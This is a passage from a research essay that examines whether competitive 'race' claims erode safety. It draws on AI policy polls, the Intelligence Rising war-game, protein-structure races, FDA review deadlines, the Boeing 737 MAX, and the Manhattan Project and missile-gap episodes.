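Race talk may still be harmful, even though respondents reacted weakly to the call to stay ahead. Every respondent, including those who read no article, was first told that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what a further argument added. A second limitation is that the questions concerned military spending, and someone who wants more of it may still want long safety tests for commercial models.

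Officials may respond differently from the public. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to a webinar about AI. Some emails stressed economic and geopolitical competition, including a story about growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others stressed ethics, including a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

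Schiff and Schiff measured legislators' engagement with emails by counting clicks, registrations and attendance. Emails that told a story drew about 30% more engagement than emails that simply described the organisation sending them, and emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics. A legislator might click on a story about China out of alarm, curiosity or disagreement, so the experiment measured what gets officials' attention but not what they then want to do about speed or regulation.

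In more recent polls, voters were asked to choose directly between safety and the race. In March 2025, 62% of American voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, and 20% preferred fewer rules, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. In April 2026, the firm told 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules might give China the lead, and a majority still preferred them, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

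Voters seem to choose safety despite their concern about China. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at six or more. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it important for the country to be the leader in AI (54% compared with 34%).

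These polls show that the China argument does not persuade most voters to give up safety rules, but they don't measure how many it does persuade. That would require asking comparable groups the same question with and without mentioning China. Swartz gives no exact percentages, and Change Research's two questions differed in wording and were asked a year apart.

Small changes to the options in a forced choice can have large effects on people's answers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred the ban when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. Majorities of 59% to 78% supported federal oversight of AI in all eight wordings the poll used, but the report does not compare answers with and without an argument about China.

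*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a newer experiment that varies whether a proposed regulation aims at safety or innovation, whether governments or private firms develop it, and whether it applies nationally or internationally. The design could almost serve as a test of race claims, but the experiment does not include one, and its hypotheses do not mention China or falling behind. Adding a sentence about a rival to a random half of the proposals would show how much that sentence reduces support for safety.

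No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an urgency claim on AI developers. A researcher could give staff at several AI companies the same test results and draft release date, tell half of them that a competitor is about to launch, and ask everyone how much more testing they would want. Their answers might still differ from what they would do with their company's money at stake.

### Role-playing the race

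Some people who work on AI have acted out such decisions in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which two teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two more represent technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game grew out of a looser exercise, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes. The purposes of that exercise included education and raising awareness as well as exploring possible futures.

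Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology is AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

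When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Company teams spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but in the final stages they either neglected it until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, facilitators offered the deploying team the option to wait, but no team delayed the final deployment over safety concerns.

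Teams that fell behind hurried, and in quite a few games the runner-up also launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing, much as Katzke and Futerman expect real states to do. Stealing a rival's models or research secrets was one of the most common moves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone.

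Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Three of the four authors designed and ran the game, and the paper relies on their recollections. Facilitators completed the standard notes for only 17 of the 43 games. The players tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America, and at least 39 games included some who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

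The rules also produced some of the results. The designers gave teams conditions for victory, made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A team on the final turn had little reason to wait, since the game was about to end and its players, unlike real executives, would not have to live with the consequences of a disaster. But many of these players already knew about the dangers of AI and still deployed, so ignorance of the risk cannot explain all of their choices.

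Groups from AI companies played in four of the games, and in at least ten games more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. The paper does not report separately how these players behaved. Even if it did, readers could not tell how the race affected them, because every team was in a race from the start and no comparison group played the same game without one.

Some teams paused before reaching the most advanced AI to leave time to verify safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this frequently led to better outcomes, although they thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and when a facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, at least one usually would not.

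## Rivalry, deadlines and quality in science, medicine and aviation

Structural biologists study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Most compete to publish a structure first, but some have little reason to care who is first, and they come close to being the comparison group that the *Intelligence Rising* games lacked. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores everyone's work on the same scales. Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive in *Race to the Bottom* to measure how competition affects quality.

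### Racing to publish a protein

To solve a protein's structure, a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a three-dimensional model to the data. Taking more time usually gives a better structure, but it also gives another team the chance to publish first. Hill and Stein expected the pressure to publish early to be worst for the proteins that most interest other scientists, because those attract the most teams. They estimated this interest, which they call a protein's potential, by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper describing its structure in the first three years. The predictions used only facts known beforehand, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They explain about 18% of the variation in actual citations, so the measure of potential is rough, though a scientist choosing a project also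 has to guess a protein's potential.

Hill and Stein's full sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, using only the structures from researchers who compete to publish.

| | How they measured it | High potential compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted a near-identical structure when the winner's came out | 3.8 percentage points more likely, up from about 6% |
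| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure | About two and a half months less, down from about 1.8 years |
| Quality | An index of three technical scores | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The three scores measure how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back for checking, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so researchers cannot inflate their own. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations would put an average structure below about three-quarters of the others.

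Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the effect by only about 10%, so the effect probably isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. The same lead researchers also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their others, by about half a standard deviation, which suggests that the effect doesn't come only from careless scientists being drawn to famous proteins.

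The best check comes from structural-genomics groups, whose publicly funded scientists try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for everyone else, so they had much less to lose if another team finished first. If quality fell with potential only because important proteins are harder to work on, it should have fallen just as steeply for these groups. It fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for them and about 0.65 for the competing researchers. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, roughly 0.4, to competition. The structural-genomics groups also spent more time on important proteins than on others, while the competing researchers spent less.

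This reasoning assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential equally in both groups. It may not, because the structural-genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins. But the two groups did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, so a general difference in skill or equipment probably doesn't explain the result. If the structural-genomics groups also raced a little, 0.4 is an underestimate.

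One of Hill and Stein's results fits poorly with the claim that racing lowers quality. Teams whose structures had been in a race finished about five months sooner, but quality was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein explain that their measure captures only races that happened and reached a late stage, whereas scientists respond to races they fear. That is reasonable, but a noisy measure should have hidden the effect on speed about as much as the effect on quality. Perhaps contested proteins also attract the strongest teams. Hill and Stein tried to get around such problems by comparing human proteins, which are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, with those of other organisms. The comparison suggests that this much extra competition shortens projects by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations, if human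 proteins differ in quality only because of the competition.

### Fear of a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would submit a paper after 11 months, while the rest said 17 months. This may be the closest available evidence of how urgency claims affect skilled people planning their own work.

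The effect on care was much smaller. Scientists who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower on an index of six checks they would make before submitting, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the more demanding checks. The survey also went to about 100,000 researchers in other fields, and most fields showed less time and somewhat fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten replied, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a check. Still, the answers suggest that much of the time saved in a race can come from something other than skipping these checks, perhaps from working longer hours or dropping other projects.

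Scientists also seem to exaggerate the threat of being beaten by rivals. According to a summary by iSchools, an association of information schools, 877 structural biologists surveyed significantly overestimated both how likely this was and how much it would harm them. On average, they put the chance at 27%. In the main sample of *Race to the Bottom*, only about 8% of structures from competing researchers were in a race, although that figure leaves out races that ended early.

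Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the second team's paper receives 21% fewer citations and is less likely to appear in a top journal. But a 2023 draft of *Scooped!* found that coming second reduced the chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%, and concluded that these contests are not winner-take-all. Structural biologists therefore resemble the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model who thinks the follower is closer than it is, because they give up quality to guard against a loss that is smaller and rarer than they believe.

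Other teams later solved many of the hurried structures again, and Hill and Stein estimate that this recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch, which costs roughly $120,000 each time. They put the total cost of this repeat work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Other scientists get some benefit from earlier release, which this estimate does not subtract. A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug takes a more precise one, and about 35% of the competing researchers' structures fall short of a common standard for sharpness.

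### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines can also cause haste. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency agreed to a target of deciding on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

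Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the weeks before the deadlines. In the original paper, the odds that a manufacturer later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. *News Briefs* lists four of the deadline drugs that left the market, including the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

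Drugs that missed the deadline did better than those approved right at it, as one would expect if the extra review time prevented mistakes. Reviewers might instead have approved the easy cases early and left the doubtful ones until the deadline, but then the drugs that missed it should have done at least as badly.

The estimate is imprecise, however, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The original 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large. FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal, saying that the data contained errors about individual drugs and that the differences were not statistically significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by the main conclusion. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among deadline approvals.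 The direction of the effect is plausible, but the fivefold figure that newspapers repeated is not settled.

These studies examine what happens when a reviewer must decide by a fixed date, whatever the reason for the date. They don't measure rivalry, because the FDA has no competitor. Fixed dates matter for AI because an urgency claim often reaches testers as a launch date, and they may never hear the argument behind it. Hegseth's 30-day target for giving new models to the armed forces is a deadline of this kind. The studies also leave out patients who benefited because a good drug arrived 14 months sooner, and a full judgement of the deadlines would have to count them.

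### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737, a 1960s design. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 rather than replacing it. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that drew on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

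The new engines were larger and sat differently on the aircraft, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 on board.

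The House committee documented how schedule and cost shaped the aircraft:

- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of simulator work.
- In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup airspeed indicator. It cost too much and might have obliged airlines to train pilots in simulators, which Boeing wanted to avoid.
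- Also in 2013, staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact".
- Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, set to milestones such as the first flight.

The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, called the clock an "excitement generator". WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, told reporters that such clocks made clear to employees that timelines came before safety. The clock is weak evidence either way. The avoidance of simulator training is stronger evidence, because Boeing was selling the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s could switch to it cheaply. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved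 necessary. This agreement made a safety precaution directly expensive and gave Boeing a reason to keep pilots and regulators from thinking of MCAS as new.

Boeing had warnings about MCAS. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed, and within hours the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

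Airbus was a real and close rival, so the urgency claim was true in 2011, at least about the need to offer airlines something soon. It is less clear that Boeing would have lost the market by taking more care afterwards. Lion Air ordered 201 MAX aircraft in November 2011, almost a year after Airbus's announcement, and the MAX became Boeing's best-selling jet before its first crash. A second sensor would hardly have changed those sales. Boeing was not short of money either. The economist William Lazonick, whose figures the committee cites, calculated that it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019.

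Several other causes had little to do with Airbus. The FAA delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the agency but remained on Boeing's payroll. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test pilot's ten-second response time, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on another aircraft. Many Boeing employees traced the decline to the company's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they said, financial goals displaced engineering ones. On the Lion Air aircraft, a mechanic had installed a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and the crew that first encountered the fault did not record how they had overcome it.

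A single case has no comparison group, so it cannot show what Boeing would have built without competition from Airbus. Delegating oversight to Boeing would have been a weakness even without that competition. The most defensible reading is that competition gave Boeing reasons to rush and to hide information, and weak oversight let it do both.

### Competition without more crashes

American airlines provide the main evidence that rivalry does not always reduce safety. Until 1978 the federal government decided which routes they could fly and what fares they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act removed those controls, and critics feared that price wars would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. New carriers appeared and fares fell, yet the rate of fatal accidents kept declining. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the research in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign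 that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall.

Better aircraft, navigation and warning systems were also making flying safer, and accidents had begun to decline long before 1978. Safety did not deteriorate as predicted, so any harm from competition was smaller than the gains from these improvements. Accidents might still have fallen faster without that competition. The law freed fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place, so airlines could compete by filling more seats but could not legally skip inspections.

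In an earlier paper, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. Competition that pushes a weak firm towards bankruptcy could therefore reduce safety even if competition among healthy firms does not. Most of Rose's data come from before deregulation, so they reflect the effect of thin profits more than the effect of rivalry. Boeing's case shows that a rich company can cut corners too.

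### What made the difference, and what holds for AI

Competition improves safety when customers can recognise a safer product and will pay for it. Airlines have a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes, which are public and frightening. MCAS, however, was invisible to passengers and even to the pilots who flew with it. Customers of AI companies soon notice if a model makes frequent mistakes in their own work, so competition should reduce those mistakes. But they have little way to tell whether the model would help someone make a weapon or would evade its operators' control. Publishing scores helps only if rewards depend on them. The Protein Data Bank made quality scores available for every structure, but scientists still gain most from being first with an important structure.

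Legal liability depends on tracing harm to its source, which is often harder with AI than with aircraft. Flight recorders and wreckage let investigators identify MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, as a cause within months, and regulators around the world grounded the plane after the second crash. But the threat of a penalty deters a company only from risks it believes are real. Boeing assumed that pilots could handle an MCAS malfunction, so it saw little reason to redesign the system before the first crash. A hurried AI developer may also sincerely believe that its model is safe.

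The contrast between the airlines and Boeing suggests that inspection matters most. An inspector needs enough independence to delay the product and enough information to know when a delay is justified, and the FAA lacked both with the MAX. AI developers do much of their own pre-release testing, and their testers, like Boeing's delegated employees, work for the company that wants to launch. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they often depend on the developer for access and may have little time before release. Judging by the drug studies, even a public agency with real authority may do worse work against a deadline. The 2016 redesign of MCAS also suggests that a significant change should reopen the review. Developers can alter a model or its safeguards after testing ends, so the system in use may differ from the one that was approved.

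Haste is also much easier to defend when a product's faults appear gradually and can be fixed. Racing cost structural biology billions of dollars, but later teams could redo poor structures, and few people were hurt in the meantime. A company can likewise correct or withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers. But it cannot recall a model whose files it has released for anyone to download, and a correction may come too late for an accident that spreads quickly.

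Finally, extra time has to improve safety. Hill and Stein note that hurrying lowers quality when quality comes from steady effort, but might not when it depends on chance breakthroughs. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is mostly steady effort, so shortening the tests, as some developers have done, should make them miss more. Finding a reliable way to control systems more capable than people may depend on a breakthrough. In that case, a developer could wait three months and be no safer, unless somebody used the time for that research.

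## The German bomb and the missile gap

Boeing had a real and close rival, but in two nuclear cases the rival was far behind or had stopped racing, so actual competition cannot explain the hurry. One is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, which people now often cite as a model for AI. The other is the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared between 1957 and 1961.

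### A race that Germany had left

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom in 1938, and the country had leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. Many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. When Allied attacks damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for uranium reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it, according to HistoryNet.

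American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work, but assumed that German scientists knew what his own scientists knew and might have started earlier. The warning also helped him get the faster American programme he wanted.

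Compton was right about what the Germans knew. But in 1942 they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that was beyond their means, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued with modest research into reactors. Germany dropped out partly because it underestimated the Americans, who had sped up because they overestimated the German program.

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because Heisenberg was too easy to keep track of and there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the United States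 was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

The strongest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, they seized papers in Strasbourg, and their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Wellerstein writes that Groves still does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945. Groves had required proof that was almost impossible to get before Germany surrendered.

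### Why the work went on

By then the project had other purposes. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan were the intended target. The bomb had been meant to deter Hitler from using one of his own, but it was becoming a weapon to use first against a country that had none.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the project when the threat of a German bomb, the original reason for the work, had gone. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked at a private dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of the news from the Alsos mission. He sailed for Britain on Christmas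 Eve 1944, apparently the only scientist to leave for that reason.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were correct and wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these scientists a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

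This is Rotblat's recollection, decades later, of colleagues who stayed. It is still useful evidence, because fear of a German bomb had brought the scientists to Los Alamos, but none of the reasons he lists for their staying depended on one. Security officials forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard the case for stopping from the one person who had acted on it.

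It is hard to tell whether the mistaken belief about the German bomb made accidents at Los Alamos more likely. The two physicists killed by accidents with a plutonium core there, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, were irradiated in August 1945 and May 1946, after Germany had surrendered.

### Five hundred missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside experts under Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). The panel warned that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber force that would carry out any American nuclear attack, might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959. It called the next two years critical and the risk unacceptable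 "if we fail to act at once".

Five days later the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner in a crash programme. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces that number to an earlier bomber forecast, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. The Air Force had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers because its analysts thought a Soviet attack would need that many. CIA economists then read the tail numbers on photographed bombers and worked out that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, and in Kaplan's account Air Force analysts essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the 500.

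The forecasts of February 1960 were somewhat lower. CIA historians later compared them with the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

| | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Burr (2010), a historian who edits declassified nuclear records, gives higher actual figures of 16 for 1961, 56 for 1962 and 122 for 1963. Even by his count, the forecasts for those years were several times too high.

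The analysts had one good reason to expect wide deployment, since the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM. In fact the Soviets had found it too cumbersome and decided to build only a few while they developed a better one. But there were signs that the forecasts were wrong. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed about twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, and inferred that the CIA had missed most of them. The CIA slowly concluded instead that the Soviets were running few tests because they were in no rush to deploy. Its analysts also estimated that a programme of 500 missiles might need as many as half a million construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them.

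### Who gained from the high numbers

The Air Force gained most directly from high forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which helped justify a large American missile force and a bigger share of the budget than the Army and Navy received. In August 1960 it raised its forecast for mid-1963 to 700 Soviet missiles. The CIA's preferred figure was 400, and the Army and Navy said 200. The lowest forecast was the closest, but it was still more than double the true number. The Army and Navy analysts may not have been more honest, since a low forecast suited their budgets too.

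Lanphier's company stood to sell more missiles. He took his complaint to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who hoped to become president, and Symington told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited from overestimates of Soviet strength. He announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and American analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

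John F. Kennedy, then a senator, campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) counts the gap as an influence on that election, though almost any factor could have decided so close a contest. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy on the differing estimates that July. All of them were too high, but they differed by a factor of more than three, so Kennedy could have learned how widely the experts disagreed.

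Eisenhower doubted the missile gap after he asked an aide to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap. He could not explain his doubts in public because part of the evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. Pressure to settle the question led to more flights, including the one on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot the plane down.

Satellites settled the question of the missile gap. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963,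 and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented and put the current number at about 50. On 20 September, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, had argued that usable photographs covered only a tenth of the country and that there might be many more missiles in the rest.

By October 1962 the missile gap was real, but in America's favour. SAC had around 200 operational ICBMs, while the Soviets had had 38 launchers that summer. But the Soviet threat to Europe was real. The September 1961 estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

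### Flying with complete bombs

The most dangerous change in safety practice during these years was airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 9 July 1958 Air Force officers asked Eisenhower for permission to begin. *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), their script, states that aircraft had never flown with fully assembled nuclear weapons because the older designs were too hazardous. The newer "sealed-pit" weapons had their nuclear material permanently in place. The officers wanted about 1,000 flights in a year, including practice launches of bombers that normally waited on the ground.

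They told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". A fire or crash that set off the conventional explosive at one point would not cause a nuclear blast, and a bomb could explode fully only after a series of separate human or mechanical failures on the same flight. They argued that the military need far outweighed the risk.

Some officials were more cautious. John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the first trial confined to one base, Loring in Maine, so that a crash on take-off or landing could contaminate only one place. One B-52 had caught fire there in June, and another crashed nearby in early September. The trial started on 15 September, but Eisenhower did not let the aircraft carry nuclear weapons until mid-October. Burr suggests that such concerns may have been the reason. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 alert sorties.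 It eventually kept twelve armed B-52s in the air around the clock. *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*, in Time, presented these flights as the answer to Russia's growing missile force.

On 18 January 1961 SAC received permission to tell the public about the flights. Six days later a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew and releasing two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Officers briefing Eisenhower had used the same type of bomb to show how many deliberate steps a crew had to take to cause an explosion. When the aircraft broke up at Goldsboro, several of those steps happened at once and one bomb's arming sequence started. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

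Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), an official history, omits Goldsboro and describes alert operations as free of incidents until 1966. On 17 January that year a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain, and seven of the eleven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. Clean-up crews removed 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

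Two years later another armed B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, and also spread radioactive debris. The bomber had been watching the base's missile-warning radar. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that such a flight could have caused the false warning it was meant to prevent, because a crash into the radar might have looked like the start of an attack.

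None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. When the bombs' conventional explosives detonated at Palomares, they did not set off a nuclear explosion, as the officers had promised Eisenhower. SAC also flew its much larger airborne alert during the Cuban missile crisis without a crash. But the officers wrongly treated the safeguards as if they could fail only one at a time. They also described the risk of a single flight, although the programme involved thousands. If the chance of a nuclear explosion had been one in a million per flight, 6,000 flights would have carried a combined risk of about 0.6%.

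### How much of this came from the gap?

The missile gap did not start the alert programme. SAC planners were presenting the idea of keeping armed bombers on the ground, ready to take off, in March 1956, and they began testing it that November. Power started regular ground alert on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik and five weeks before the Gaither report. SAC's official history cites Soviet hydrogen bombs, bombers and missile development as the reasons, along with the belief that a weaker enemy would rely on surprise.

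The missile forecasts mattered more to airborne alert. Bombers waiting on the ground had to take off within 15 minutes. That was fast enough only if someone saw the attack coming, and missiles arrive much faster than bombers. When Power urged Congress in February 1959 to "get on with this airborne alert", he said Khrushchev had to know that he could not strike with impunity.

Supporters of the flights could defend them even if the Soviet Union did not have more missiles, however. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, argued that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a first strike. He thought comparing the two sides' missile totals was beside the point, because a country with more missiles than its enemy could still lose its bombers on the ground.

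The absolute number of Soviet missiles still mattered to this argument. SAC had about 100 bases, and four launchers could not have destroyed them in a surprise attack. By Kaplan's account, the Army and Navy figures implied no great danger to SAC until mid-1963, when missiles in submarines and protected silos would be harder to destroy. RAND's analysts tested whether their conclusions held for a smaller attack, but only down to 150 missiles. They got their figures only from the Air Force and did not know that other agencies predicted about 50.

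Two other facts weaken the link between the flights and the missile gap. Eisenhower approved the first armed flights even though he doubted the gap existed, and the flights continued for more than six years after the September 1961 estimate. They ended shortly after the Thule crash, but SAC's history attributes this mainly to their cost and the arrival of reliable American missiles, with the accidents as a contributing cause.

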